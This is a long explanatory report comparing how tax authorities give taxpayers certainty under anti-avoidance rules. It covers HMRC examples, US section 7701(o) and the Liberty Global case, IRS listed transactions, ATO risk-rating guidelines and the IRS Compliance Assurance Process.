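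The main defence of examples like these is that taxpayers can learn a method from them. HMRC asks much the same questions about each arrangement, following the factors in the Act, including whether the taxable amount differs from the real gain or loss. A taxpayer can find the closest example, list how their own arrangement differs, and consider whether any difference would change the answer to one of those questions.

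In one example, an employer gives a vintage car as a bonus to a senior employee who collects them, partly to save the employee national insurance contributions of about 2% of its value. HMRC accepts this because the rules deliberately treat payments in kind differently from cash, and the employee keeps the car. In another example, a company sets its directors' bonuses in cash but pays them in platinum sponge, an industrial material for which they have no use. The directors have a bank sell it the same day. HMRC calls this abusive because the directors were always going to receive cash.

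Suppose an employer gives a wine collector £40,000 of wine as a bonus, and she sells half of it six months later. The wine is more like the car if she sells because her roof needs repairing, and more like the platinum if the employer had found a buyer before giving it to her. An adviser would therefore need to find out whether anyone planned the sale in advance. But if she had only vaguely expected to sell some of it, careful advisers could still disagree, because HMRC says that no single factor is conclusive and does not say how much weight each one carries.

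## Lists of protected transactions and the American economic substance doctrine

Taxpayers using HMRC's worked examples have to judge how closely their own plans resemble them. An angel list is meant to remove that step by naming the protected transactions. American companies have wanted one since 2010, when Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the tax code as section 7701(o). Congressional committee reports described four kinds of business transaction that the new section should not affect. The IRS has declined to turn them into a binding list, and in April 2026 a federal appeals court refused to let a company use them to defend a $2.4 billion deduction.

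### The test in section 7701(o)

The doctrine goes back to the Supreme Court's 1935 decision in *Gregory v. Helvering*. Evelyn Gregory wanted to take valuable shares out of her company without paying tax on a dividend. She moved them into a new company, called this a tax-free reorganisation, and dissolved the new company within days. The Court accepted that people may lawfully arrange their affairs to pay less tax. But it found that Congress had not meant to cover a "reorganisation" like this one, in which the new company never did any business.

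Later judges disagreed about whether a transaction needed both a real economic effect and a business purpose or only one of them, and Congress required both. The IRS's *Notice 2010-62* (2010) explains that a transaction passes only if, apart from federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it. Expected profit counts only if it is substantial compared with the tax saved. An expected pre-tax profit of $50,000 would therefore do little to justify a deal expected to save $10 million in tax.

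This test applies only to transactions to which the doctrine is "relevant". Congress did not define the word. It told courts to decide relevance as they would have done without section 7701(o), so they must look to the older cases. But the judges in those cases either applied the doctrine or did not apply it, without saying when it was relevant.

A taxpayer who wrongly assumes that the doctrine is not relevant, and then fails its test, owes the tax plus a penalty of 20% of the underpayment, or 40% if it did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. Taxpayers can usually avoid penalties for inaccurate returns by showing reasonable cause, such as good-faith reliance on professional advice, but Congress removed that defence for transactions that fail the test. On a $10 million underpayment, a company with a favourable opinion from an experienced tax lawyer would still owe a penalty of $2 million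 if it had disclosed the facts and $4 million if it had not.

The disclosure rules are also not fully settled. Bloomberg Tax's *Penalty Avoidance from Adequate Disclosure of Noneconomic Substance Transactions Guidance* (2022) reports that IRS lawyers advised that some taxpayers must file two forms to get the lower penalty rate. The lawyers also noted that the agency could not argue that the notice imposing this requirement had the force of law.

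### The four kinds of basic business transaction

The 2010 reports acknowledged that companies often make ordinary business choices largely or entirely for tax reasons, and that courts and officials had long respected those choices. The IRS repeated the four kinds in instructions to its examiners the following year, which Mondaq's *Waiting for Guidance* summarises:

- Choosing between debt and equity to finance a business.
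- Choosing between an American and a foreign corporation to make a foreign investment.
- Choosing to carry out a corporate organisation or reorganisation under the part of the tax code that governs them.
- Choosing to use a related company in a transaction, provided that the parties charge the prices unrelated parties would have agreed and meet the other applicable rules.

Without some protection, companies could fail the purpose test on any of the listed transactions. Suppose a manufacturer lends $60 million to a new subsidiary, choosing a loan over shares only because interest is deductible. The subsidiary needs the money for a factory, but the choice of a loan has no non-tax purpose. If the IRS could apply the doctrine to that choice alone, it could challenge the interest deductions on an ordinary business loan.

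*IRS Issues Guidance under Codified “Economic Substance” Doctrine*, by the law firm Troutman, adds that the legislative history also protects incentives that Congress deliberately created, such as tax credits for renewable energy. Otherwise, a wind farm that makes money only because of its credit would fail a test that ignores tax, and denying the credit for that reason would defeat the credit's purpose.

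The protection for reorganisations cannot cover everything a taxpayer calls a reorganisation, since the taxpayer in Gregory used that label too. Officials still have to decide whether a deal is one. The protection is also weaker than a statutory exemption because Congress left the four kinds of transaction out of the text of section 7701(o).

### Notice 2010-62 and the rules for examiners

Six months after Congress acted, the IRS announced in Notice 2010-62 that it and the Treasury did not intend to issue general guidance on the types of transaction to which the doctrine applies. It also refused to issue private letter rulings on whether the doctrine was relevant to a transaction or whether a transaction passed the test. The IRS did assure taxpayers that it would continue to treat the doctrine as irrelevant to a tax benefit if authorities before 2010 had done so.

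*The Tax Adviser* (2010), an accountancy magazine, called the missing list the notice's most notable feature. The law firm Miller & Chevalier pointed out that the IRS had not even mentioned the congressional explanation. The firm thought taxpayers might now worry about something as ordinary as a "check-the-box" election, in which a business chooses whether the IRS treats it as a separate corporation. According to Alvarez & Marsal's *Substance, Form and Ambiguity* (2014), the IRS said in December 2013 that it would not issue an angel list or the further guidance that practitioners expected.

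The IRS issued a second notice in October 2014, but it did not contain a list of protected transactions. The IRS said it would generally treat connected steps with a common objective as one transaction, but might examine a tax-motivated step separately if the taxpayer did not need that step to achieve its business goal. This leaves companies unsure which part of a deal has to pass the economic substance test.

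The IRS relied partly on internal controls to protect ordinary business. Its 2011 directive required examiners in the large-business division to get approval from a Director of Field Operations, a senior executive, before applying the doctrine. The directive described the four basic choices as cases where the doctrine was likely not appropriate. Mondaq (2011) lists other questions that examiners had to answer before seeking approval, such as whether another argument would fit the problem better, whether Congress had designed a credit to encourage the transaction, and whether courts had declined to apply the doctrine to similar transactions. The taxpayer could also explain its position to the executive before the decision.

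These controls probably discouraged examiners from adding the doctrine to routine disputes, since doing so took work and a senior colleague's agreement. But taxpayers had no right to that restraint, and the IRS could change the procedure without changing the law. In April 2022 it stopped requiring executive approval, leaving the decision with examiners and their managers. A company that reorganised in 2020, expecting an executive to review any challenge, could therefore face an audit in 2023 without that safeguard.

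### The argument over an angel list

Supporters of an angel list can argue that good advice, a taxpayer's usual protection when the law is uncertain, is no defence against the penalties. A list would remove that risk from ordinary dealings, and it would cost the government little in cases it never meant to challenge. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, calls the relevance requirement an "important guardrail", though it asks courts to enforce a threshold and does not rely only on a list.

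Angry Bear's *ABA Tax Section Report on the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2011), a blog post responding to tax lawyers who wanted more clarity, defends the doctrine's uncertainty. It warns that a more exact definition would stop judges from adapting the doctrine to unforeseen abuses, and argues that some doubt discourages the most aggressive claims. That is a fair argument against defining the whole doctrine, but it applies less well to the manufacturer's loan, because doubt about an ordinary loan does little to deter a shelter that uses none of the protected choices.

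A more serious problem is that taxpayers can combine protected steps, as the British second-home scheme combined two harmless reliefs. If officials approve ten steps after studying each one alone, a planner can choose four of them in 210 ways, even ignoring their order, and officials have examined none of those combinations.

A list could deal with this by protecting a choice only when it stands alone, or by excluding anything that forms part of a tax-avoidance plan. The second condition would again require the manufacturer to prove its purpose. The first condition is clearer, but companies usually form a subsidiary or reorganise before a sale, an investment or a merger, so they would need to know when the later event counts as part of the same transaction.

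The protection a list gives also depends on who issues it. Congress could enact a binding exemption. An IRS list would not settle the law in the same way, although the Tax Court has previously refused to let the agency argue against taxpayers who followed its published rulings. A committee report gives less protection than either, and Liberty Global relied on one without success.

### Project Soy

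*Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), a case in the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, concerned a scheme that the company had built partly from transactions it considered basic. Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company with a British parent, controlled the Belgian group Telenet through a British subsidiary. The subsidiary was going to sell Telenet to the parent at a gain of $2.4 billion, and Liberty Global wanted to avoid American tax on the gain.

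Liberty Global used a gap in the 2017 tax reform. In a sale like that of Telenet, the tax code treats the gain as a dividend, up to the amount of the foreign company's accumulated earnings, and section 245A can allow a deduction for the whole dividend. Ordinarily, American shareholders would already have paid an annual tax on the kind of earnings Liberty Global created, and those earnings would not then support the deduction. But the annual tax applied only if there was an American shareholder on the last day of the foreign company's tax year. If Liberty Global created earnings on paper and sold Telenet before that day, it could avoid the tax and still use the earnings for the deduction.

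The plan, codenamed Project Soy, went through sixteen versions. Liberty Global carried out the final one over four days in December 2018:

1. Telenet's operating company reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion, which gave its holding company a large financial claim against it.
2. The holding company acquired a financing company from the operating company for $4. For American tax purposes, the financing company's loans to the operating company now belonged to the holding company.
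3. The operating company replaced some ordinary shares with debt and debt-like preferred shares. It also changed its legal form, so that American tax law treated it as a separate corporation. The tax code treated this as an exchange between the two companies and recognised a gain, although the business stayed in the same group.
4. The British subsidiary sold the holding company to the British parent for a $3.2 billion note, making the $2.4 billion gain.

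According to the district court, the first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings, more than enough to turn the whole gain into a deductible dividend. The Treasury issued a regulation in 2019 to close the gap retroactively. Liberty Global first filed a return that followed the regulation, then amended the return and sued for a refund of almost $110 million. The district court found the regulation invalid because the Treasury had not asked for public comment before issuing it.

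The government then invoked the economic substance doctrine. Liberty Global admitted that none of the first three steps meaningfully changed its economic position or served a substantial non-tax purpose. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, because forming a corporation, choosing its tax classification and deciding how to finance it are basic business transactions. The district court disagreed and disregarded the three steps, which left no paper earnings to support the deduction.

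### How the judges divided

On 21 April 2026 the Tenth Circuit upheld that decision by two votes to one. Judge Murphy, writing for the majority, held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the tax code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. Liberty Global had not argued on appeal that Congress intended the benefit it claimed.

The majority also rejected the defence based on basic transactions. Section 7701(o) defines a transaction to include a series of transactions, so the judges examined Project Soy as a whole and found that it was not basic. They warned that advisers would otherwise "inoculate" complicated schemes by adding protected steps. They did not decide whether the doctrine can apply to a standalone basic transaction, so the manufacturer in the earlier example still has no firm answer about its loan.

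Judge Eid dissented, arguing that Congress had no reason to add the word "relevant" if the doctrine applies whenever a transaction fails the two-part test. She concluded from the cases before 2010 that the doctrine is relevant only when the wording of a tax provision depends on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive. For example, a court must look at economic reality to decide whether somebody has suffered a "loss" or owes a "debt", but not to determine a company's choice of tax classification or the date of a sale.

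Eid relied on *Cottage Savings* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let a savings association deduct losses on mortgages that it had exchanged for others of nearly equal value. The association made the exchange to claim the losses and ended up in almost the same economic position. But the mortgages really had fallen in value, and Eid considered Liberty Global's gain equally real. She also objected to the government's description of Telenet's new earnings as artificial, because the government would have taxed those same earnings if Liberty Global had kept Telenet until 31 December.

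That is a good objection to the word "artificial", but it does not remove the mismatch. If the government had taxed the earnings, they would not have supported the deduction. Liberty Global wanted to leave the earnings out of the annual tax and still count them for the deduction. Eid answered that Congress, not a court, should correct such a drafting error.

Her approach would give advisers a more definite question, because they could start with the words of each provision, but it would have let Project Soy escape the doctrine. The majority's approach applies to such schemes but requires a company to predict what a judge will think Congress intended. That prediction was easy in Project Soy, where the company did not argue that Congress intended the result. It would be harder with a relief that Congress enacted for several reasons.

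Commentators disagreed about the decision. Federal Tax Procedure's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) defends the majority and calls the steps farcical. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) sees a risk for planning that relies on applying detailed rules literally, and complains that the court gave no test for when the doctrine is relevant. The majority did describe one situation in which it is, but a company planning a different kind of deal would learn little from that.

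### Patel and the possible Supreme Court appeal

In November 2025 the Tax Court had unanimously taken a different view of the statute. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the court held in *Patel v. Commissioner* that judges must separately decide whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant before applying it. The court found support for this in the text and legislative history of section 7701(o), and looked at how earlier courts had treated similar tax benefits.

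The Patels still lost, as the court found that the arrangements, in which an eye doctor's practice paid small insurance companies linked to the family, lacked economic substance. Olivo (2026), in *Tax Court Can't Override Insurance Regulators, 5th Circ. Told*, reports the couple's argument on appeal that the Tax Court had overstepped state insurance regulators. A separate relevance test may therefore protect fewer taxpayers than its supporters hope.

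Davis Polk suggests that the Tax Court could reconcile the two cases by treating congressional intent as the relevance test. Until it does, the answer may depend on where a taxpayer lives or does business, because the Tax Court generally follows its own decisions unless the appeals court for that taxpayer has ruled differently. A company in Denver is therefore in a weaker position than one in an area whose appeals court has not addressed the question.

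On 5 June 2026, Liberty Global asked the Tenth Circuit to reconsider its April decision. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026) reports that business groups supported the request, arguing that the decision conflicted with *Patel* and with a Sixth Circuit decision on tax-favoured export companies. The court denied rehearing in its *Liberty Global* order of 17 August. Judges Hartz, Tymkovich and Eid voted to rehear the case, and Eid wrote a dissent that the other two joined.

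On 3 November Liberty Global disclosed that it intended to petition the Supreme Court, and on 2 December McDermott Will & Schulte's *Latest Tax Updates* (2026) still described the petition as planned. The normal 90-day deadline would have expired in mid-November, but a justice can extend it by up to 60 days. In the spring, Davis Polk had rated the chance of a hearing as somewhat low because the appeals courts had not yet disagreed about what section 7701(o) means.

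The company faces a separate government action to collect about $284 million in tax and penalties for 2018. The law firm Proskauer reports that the Tenth Circuit imposed a 40% penalty, but the court's opinion deals only with the refund claim and imposes no such penalty.

### Lists of forbidden schemes

The IRS will not publish a list of safe transactions, but it does identify certain schemes in published guidance as tax avoidance, and these are called "listed transactions". Participants and their main advisers must report them, and the advisers must also keep lists of the clients involved. Listing a scheme lets the IRS identify which returns to examine and warn possible buyers that an audit is likely, but it does not itself cancel the tax benefit.

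Promoters can easily change a detail, so the reporting duty also covers "substantially similar" transactions. Under the regulations, a transaction is substantially similar if it has a similar tax result and either similar facts or a similar tax strategy, and taxpayers must read the phrase broadly in favour of disclosure. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Accuser Becomes the Accused* cites IRS decisions that applied the phrase, including a private letter ruling that compared an arrangement with one in a 1995 notice. Taxpayers can therefore get individual rulings on whether an arrangement resembles a listed one, although the IRS refuses to rule on economic substance.

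In *Green Valley Investors* (2022), the Tax Court set aside a notice that put certain land conservation deals on the forbidden list. Investors in these deals claimed large deductions for giving up the right to develop land. The IRS had not invited public comment before issuing the notice, and the regulation aimed at Project Soy had the same defect. The Treasury listed the deals again by regulation in 2024. Consultation lets honest taxpayers object to a badly drawn description, but promoters can keep selling a scheme until it ends.

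If a blacklist omits a scheme, the IRS loses an early warning but can still challenge it under the economic substance doctrine. If an angel list wrongly protects a scheme, the government may have to accept the tax loss from everyone who relied on the list before the correction. An overly broad blacklist makes honest people file extra forms and risk penalties if they miss one, while an angel list that is too narrow leaves them with the uncertainty they already had.

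Vague wording is also less of a problem in a blacklist than in an angel list. A taxpayer unsure whether a deal is "substantially similar" to a blacklisted one can report it and still claim the benefit. There is no comparable precaution for a taxpayer who is unsure whether an exception to an angel list applies, because disclosure would reduce the penalty without making the deal safe.

Neither list would have dealt well with Project Soy. Liberty Global began exploring the plan in June 2018, about six months after Congress created the gap, so the IRS had little time to identify the scheme and list it. An angel list that protected each basic step regardless of the wider plan would have given the company a strong defence.

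## Risk ratings in place of rulings in Australia and Britain

An authority that issues rulings or lists of protected transactions takes a position on the law and may be held to it even if it is wrong. It can avoid this by telling taxpayers only how likely it is to investigate them. If the police announced that they would not stop anyone driving below 55 kilometres an hour where the limit is 50, a driver doing 54 would still be breaking the law but would probably not be penalised. Risk ratings in tax work similarly, except that nobody knows exactly where the limit is under an anti-avoidance rule, so an arrangement rated low-risk could turn out to be avoidance and one rated high-risk could be lawful.

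The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) publishes risk ratings that taxpayers work out for themselves. HMRC gives a comparable assurance by letter to a small number of large investors.

### What a practical compliance guideline promises

The ATO sets out its ratings in practical compliance guidelines, and explained their status in June 2016 in PCG 2016/1. *Play it safe with the ATO*, a note by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, reproduces the main passages. The ATO wrote that taxpayers could safely "swim between the flags", which mark the patrolled water on Australian beaches, by choosing arrangements it describes as low risk. Other guidelines offer a workable method where the law is uncertain or expensive to follow, according to the ATO's *Practical compliance guidelines*.

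In its guidelines, the ATO usually includes a promise that the Commissioner of Taxation will administer the law as described for anyone who follows the guideline in good faith, as in *Effects of the Addendum to Taxation Ruling 2002/14* (2016). A public ruling gives more protection because it binds the Commissioner on how the law applies to everyone it covers.

The difference between a public ruling and a guideline matters when the ATO turns out to have been wrong. Suppose a consultant relies on published material and later turns out to have underpaid her tax by $40,000. She owes none of it if she relied on the binding part of a public ruling, but all of it if she relied on a guideline. The ATO's *How our advice and guidance protects you* states that she would normally escape penalties in the second case. She would also escape interest for the period before the ATO identified the shortfall,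 if she had relied on the guideline reasonably and in good faith.

The ATO also says it will generally stand by its guidance unless it has a good and substantial reason not to. The consultant probably could not enforce that promise, because Australian courts have been much less willing than English ones to hold officials to a legitimate expectation. Her main protection is therefore that the ATO is unlikely to examine her tax affairs.

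That protection makes little difference to a company's accounts. International accounting standards require a company to assume that the tax authority will examine its affairs and know all the relevant facts. A company with a doubtful position may therefore have to record a liability for the tax even if the ATO rates the arrangement as low risk, whereas a binding ruling would remove the doubt.

### Scoring a lawyer's share of her firm's profits

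PCG 2021/4 concerns professionals, such as lawyers and accountants, who direct part of their share of a firm's profit to a spouse, a family trust or a company. Australia's top personal tax rate is 45%, while companies pay 25% or 30%, so the saving can be large.

The ATO's *Assessing the risk* sets out the full method, which begins with two "gateways". First, the arrangement must have a sound commercial rationale. The ATO's warning signs include needless complexity and no apparent purpose except a tax advantage. Second, the arrangement must have no high-risk features, such as special shares that let a firm pay dividends at its discretion, or payments to an entity whose losses absorb the income. The Tax Institute's *Allocation of professional practice profits* adds that this list is not exhaustive. A professional has to pass both gateways before she can use the scoring table, so she must make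 a judgement about purpose before she calculates anything. If she fails either, the ATO may consider applying Part IVA, Australia's general anti-avoidance rule.

If she passes both, she scores her arrangement on three factors:

| Points | Share of profit entitlement she reports personally | Average tax rate on all the firm income | Her own remuneration as a share of the commercial benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
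| 1 | More than 90% | More than 40% | More than 200% |
| 2 | More than 75%, up to 90% | More than 35%, up to 40% | More than 150%, up to 200% |
| 3 | More than 60%, up to 75% | 30% to 35% | More than 100%, up to 150% |
| 4 | 50% to 60% | More than 25%, below 30% | More than 90%, up to 100% |
| 5 | More than 25%, below 50% | More than 20%, up to 25% | More than 70%, up to 90% |
| 6 | 25% or less | 20% or less | 70% or less |

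A total of 10 or less is green (low risk), 11 or 12 is amber (moderate) and 13 or more is red (high). Anyone who reports the whole entitlement personally is automatically rated green.

One of the ATO's examples concerns Julie, a lawyer who runs a practice with three others through a company. Her entitlement for the year is $800,000. She takes $380,000 as salary. The other $420,000, which includes the credit for tax the company has already paid, goes to her family trust as a dividend. The trust passes $370,000 to a company she owns and $50,000 to her husband.

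1. Julie reports $380,000 of $800,000, or 47.5%, which scores 5.
2. At 2020–21 rates, she pays $141,667 in tax, her company $96,200 and her husband $6,717. The total of $244,584 is 30.57% of $800,000, which scores 3.
3. The benchmark for her work is $325,000. Her salary is 116.9% of that, which scores 3.

Her total is 11, so the arrangement is amber, and the ATO is likely to analyse it further or begin compliance activity.

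Julie could get a green rating by taking another $20,000 as salary, leaving her company with $20,000 less. She would then report exactly half of her entitlement, which scores 4, and her other scores would stay the same. Her total would be 10 points, which is in the green zone, and she would pay $3,800 more in tax. If the whole $800,000 were taxed in her own hands, she would owe $330,667, so she would still save about $82,000 a year, at least until her company paid out its profits. According to Finlaysons' *ATO releases draft Practical Compliance Guideline PCG 2021/D2* (2021), the draft guideline stated that the ATO would "generally not allocate compliance resources" to testing low-risk arrangements. The extra $20,000 in salary would be unlikely to change a court's view of Julie's dominant purpose.

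She could not have improved her score by leaving money in the firm, because the ATO counts retained profits as part of the entitlement.

The method can also give odd results. Professionals may leave out the benchmark if it is impractical to work out an accurate one, and are then rated green with 7 points or fewer and red with 9 or more. Suppose an architect entitled to $400,000 reports half of it and sends the rest to a company taxed at 30%. She scores 4 for the share she reports and 3 for an average tax rate of just over 30%, so she is rated green. If good salary data put the benchmark at $300,000, she would score another 6 for being underpaid and be rated red with 13 points. According to CPA Australia's *New ATO PCG mitigates risk for professional firms*, further checks by the ATO may rule out compliance action where the scoring produces anomalies, but this would help the architect only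 after the ATO had begun looking at her.

### Personal services businesses

The ATO applies ratings more directly to Part IVA in PCG 2025/5, which covers people whose income is mainly a reward for their own skill or effort but who receive it through a company or trust. Under special rules dating from 2000, the person who did the work is usually taxed on this income. The rules do not apply if the company or trust passes one of several tests and counts as a "personal services business". The ATO considers that Part IVA can still apply in that case, although some taxpayers had concluded that passing a test left them free to split the income with their families.

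The ATO's *General anti-avoidance rules and PSI* gives the example of Jason, a computer analyst whose trust receives $120,000 for his work. After $25,000 of deductions, the trust pays Jason $50,000 and distributes the remaining $45,000 to his wife and children, who pay tax at the lowest rate. The ATO says Part IVA may apply.

Jason receives about 53% of the net income. A partner in a larger firm with that share would score only 4 on the first factor in PCG 2021/4 and could easily fall in the green zone. The ATO explains the difference in its *Spotlight on personal services income compliance focus* (2026). A larger practice earns some of its profit from staff, systems and capital, whereas Jason's trust sells only his labour. But a growing firm moves gradually from one position to the other, and the treatment of a split can change a great deal when the ATO switches to the other guideline.

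PCG 2025/5 does not use a points system. According to the accounting firm RSM, an arrangement is low risk if the individual pays tax on all the net income at their marginal rate, and high risk if another entity pays tax on it at a lower rate. Jacobson (2026), in *Part IVA looms over PSI rules*, stresses that the ratings describe how likely the ATO is to review an arrangement, not how likely Part IVA is to apply. No amount of diverted income is safe, though the ATO is more likely to pursue large amounts.

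Mallesons' *Out of the (PSI) frying pan into the (Part IVA) fire* (2024), a law firm's note on the draft, reports an exception under which keeping some income in the entity could still be low risk if the dominant purpose was clearly not to obtain a tax benefit. But the draft did not discuss dominant purpose in substance, so a taxpayer relying on the exception had to settle the hardest legal question without guidance.

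The ATO has also given taxpayers time to change their arrangements. If it begins a review between 28 November 2025 and 30 June 2027, it will not consider applying Part IVA to someone who can show a genuine attempt to move to a low-risk arrangement. The ATO says this is "not an amnesty or a safe harbour". Taxpayers who diverted large amounts may still have to correct earlier returns, and decisions the ATO has already made will stand.

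### Restructured debts and the meaning of red

New Australian rules limit the interest that companies can deduct, including interest on some loans from related companies. Many groups have reorganised their borrowing in response. In PCG 2025/2 the ATO sorts these restructures into four zones, which PwC's *Australia's new thin capitalisation regime* describes:

- White restructures need no further risk assessment, for example because the ATO has already reviewed them and found them low risk.
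- Green restructures match one of the ATO's low-risk examples and meet some general conditions.
- Yellow restructures fit neither the green nor the red zone, and the ATO has not assessed their risk.
- Red restructures are high risk, and the ATO gives priority to reviewing them.

A loss-making group that replaces a related company's loan with a bank loan out of commercial necessity can fall in the green zone. But according to RSM, a general condition for the green zone is that Part IVA would not otherwise apply. A company worried about Part IVA therefore has to decide that the rule does not apply before it can rate itself green.

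According to PwC, the ATO says the red zone is "not a presumption" that Part IVA, or the specific anti-avoidance rule for these debts, will necessarily apply. A commenter on the draft guideline asked which of the two rules was the concern in the high-risk examples. The ATO replied in its *Practical compliance guideline compendium* (2025) that the guideline did not pre-empt the application of either rule and was meant to tell taxpayers what would attract its compliance resources.

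The statement is accurate, but it gives a company in the red zone limited comfort. If the ATO reviews the restructure and issues an assessment, the company has to prove that the assessment is excessive. PwC also advises companies to be ready to disclose their own rating, since the ATO asks some of them to report it on a schedule to their tax return. The ATO can then use a red rating to decide what to review first.

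### HMRC's low-risk view

HMRC's Advance Tax Certainty Service excludes purpose tests from its clearances. For one of those tests, the unallowable purpose rule, HMRC offers a weaker assurance called a low-risk view. A company can lose its interest deductions under the rule if a main purpose of a loan is to secure a tax advantage, according to the accounting firm RPG Crouch Chapman. A similar rule covers derivatives.

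HMRC's *Low-risk view on unallowable purpose rules*, part of the service's manual, says that companies eligible for the service may request such a view. HMRC considers the request once it has accepted the company's application for a clearance, even if it later disagrees with the company about the tax treatment. It may consider other requests in "rare and compelling circumstances", which the applicant must demonstrate.

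At the early engagement meeting, HMRC is likely to ask about the commercial reasons for the loan, its tax effects in Britain and abroad, and how the company made its decisions. The battery company described earlier would find the last question awkward, because an honest answer would have to include the finance director's email about the tax saving.

If HMRC is satisfied, it issues a letter, typically lasting up to five years, confirming that it sees a low risk of a compliance intervention under the unallowable purpose rules. HMRC calls this "an indication, not a guarantee" and can still open an enquiry into any return. Its clearances approval board does not review the decision, because HMRC does not treat it as a clearance. A company that renews its clearance can apply for a new view, but it has to supply fresh documents and HMRC assesses the risk again from the start.

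The model letter describes the view as "administrative and non-binding", and HMRC may amend or withdraw it at any time, for reasons such as new facts, a change in the law, a relevant court decision, a mistake by HMRC or a change in its policy approach. A clearance from the same service would still stand if HMRC changed its mind. The letter also states that it is not a representation that HMRC will forgo future action, which probably defeats any claim to a legitimate expectation.

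Australian guidelines at least offer protection from penalties and interest, which HMRC's letter does not. The letter might still help a company show that it had taken reasonable care, and so avoid a penalty for carelessness. The company also learns that officials who read its papers saw no great cause for concern, while an Australian taxpayer who rates her own risk has no such assurance. But lenders to a large project usually want to know whether the interest on their loans is deductible, which they cannot learn from the letter.

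### Whether the zones act as law

Critics of the Australian guidelines argue that the ATO is making rules that Parliament never passed. In 2016, Hall & Wilcox reported practitioners' complaints that tax "lore" was taking the place of law. Paul Sokolowski, a tax partner at Arnold Bloch Leibler, criticises PCG 2021/4 in the firm's *New ATO practical compliance guidelines to impact professional services firms*. He argues that, anti-avoidance rules aside, no general principle of tax law requires a business to pay an owner for the work she does in it. Yet the scoring table penalises owners who take too little. He also objects that the ATO has not tried to explain how its scores relate to the law.

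The ATO replies that the guidelines are not meant to interpret the law. It has to choose which returns to examine, and if it kept its criteria secret, Julie would face the same audit risk without knowing how to reduce it. Anyone who wants an answer on the law can ask for a private ruling and challenge an unfavourable one in court.

That answer is convincing about the ATO's powers, since a red rating does not make anyone liable for tax, but less so about the effect on taxpayers, because many will change a lawful arrangement to avoid an audit. Gabriels' *ATO crackdown on profit restructuring leading to higher tax bills* reports an adviser's account of a partner in an engineering firm who was in the red zone with 30% of the profit in their own name. The partner moved to 50%, which reduced the audit risk and cost another $70,000 a year in tax. This is a single anecdote, and a court might have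 found that the partner owed the money anyway, but the partner paid without testing the question.

The same thing could happen under PCG 2025/5. Tony Greco of the Institute of Public Accountants calls the ATO's position "an untested interpretation" in Wilson (2025), *‘Nothing new’*, and says that no one has been willing to disclose their private details in a test case. Jacobson thinks the position is well founded because courts in the 1980s applied the anti-avoidance rule of the time to income splitting, but she would also welcome a judgment. If cautious taxpayers all move to low-risk arrangements by June 2027, fewer people will be left with a good case to bring.

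The history of PCG 2021/4 also supports the critics. Under the ATO's 2015 guidelines, a professional needed to meet only one of three benchmarks to be low risk. The ATO suspended those guidelines in December 2017 because people were applying them to arrangements they were never meant to cover. The replacement combined three factors into a score and, as Harwood Andrews' *The Allocation of Profits by Professional Firms* points out, added the gateways. As the ATO accepts, an arrangement could be low risk under the old guidelines and higher risk under the new ones, even though Parliament had not changed the test in Part IVA. The ATO let people in that position use the old guidelines until 30 June 2024.

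The Law Council of Australia's *Practical Compliance Guideline PCG 2021/D2* supported the ATO's efforts to identify arrangements inconsistent with the law, but its tax committee did not think the draft achieved this. The ATO could answer much of the criticism by explaining how each threshold relates to purpose, but it does not always give reasons. When a respondent asked for a green example in which a company replaces related-party debt with interest-free debt, the ATO said only that such a restructure would not be green.

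### Arrangements that nobody has rated

Taxpayers in the yellow zone of PCG 2025/2 learn only that the ATO has not assessed their arrangement and may contact them about it. Respondents to the draft asked for more levels of risk, but the ATO refused because the debt rules were new and it wanted to concentrate on telling companies what was safe. It has used more levels in other guidelines. International Tax Review's *How to self-assess your transfer pricing compliance risk in Australia* reports that the ATO's guidelines on prices between related companies generally use six zones.

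Prices and profit shares are easier to grade than loan restructures because they are numbers. A restructure can differ from the ATO's examples in many ways. An official who had seen few real cases would have little basis for calling it moderately risky, so declining to rate it is more honest than guessing. But the ATO could add ratings as it reviews yellow restructures, much as it added low-risk examples after companies commented on the draft. Until then, a company in the yellow zone that needs an answer has to apply for a private ruling, which requires giving the ATO a full description of the arrangement.

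## Cooperative compliance between tax authorities and large companies

In cooperative compliance, the same officials deal with a large company year after year, so they already know its business when a doubtful tax position comes up. A company that applies for a ruling, by contrast, has to explain its business to an official who may know nothing about it. *Non-Cooperative Compliance in the Corporate Tax Audit* quotes a 2019 description of cooperative compliance as "an exchange of transparency for certainty".

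A company in a cooperative compliance programme gives up the chance that a weak claim will go unnoticed. In return, the tax authority audits it less, so officials need a reason to believe that the company will disclose everything. Under most programmes, officials therefore review the company's tax control framework, the internal procedures that keep its returns accurate. These might specify who tells the tax department when a factory buys a machine, and how often someone tests a sample of invoices. If the procedures work, officials can check them and a few transactions instead of thousands of entries. The two sides still have to discuss doubtful points of law, which good records do not settle.

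### One doubtful position from disclosure to settlement

The IRS's published staff manual, *Compliance Assurance Process (CAP)* (2025), details the procedure for the American programme of the same name. Suppose a manufacturer in the programme spends $18 million renewing a production line, finishes on 1 April, and wants to deduct the whole amount at once as repairs. The IRS could argue that the work improved the line, in which case the company would have to spread the deduction over several years.

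The amount exceeds the threshold the company and the IRS set for the year, so the company must disclose it within 30 days, by 1 May. If it is still collecting information, it can send what it has by then and the rest by 30 June. A full disclosure covers the facts, the surrounding circumstances, the proposed treatment and the law the company relies on.

An official called the account coordinator puts the repairs on a list of issues, and the IRS team might ask for engineering reports. Once both sides agree that the disclosure is complete, the IRS ordinarily has 90 days to resolve the issue, although managers can allow more time. If the two sides reach that agreement on 30 June, the answer is due by 28 September, months before the company files its return.

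If the IRS accepts the deduction, it records this in an Issue Resolution Agreement and the company files its return on that basis. Within 30 days of filing, a company officer must state, under penalties of perjury, whether the company disclosed and resolved every material issue and reported the resolved ones as agreed. If the company did all of this, the IRS sends a full acceptance letter and aims to finish reviewing the return within 60 days of filing.

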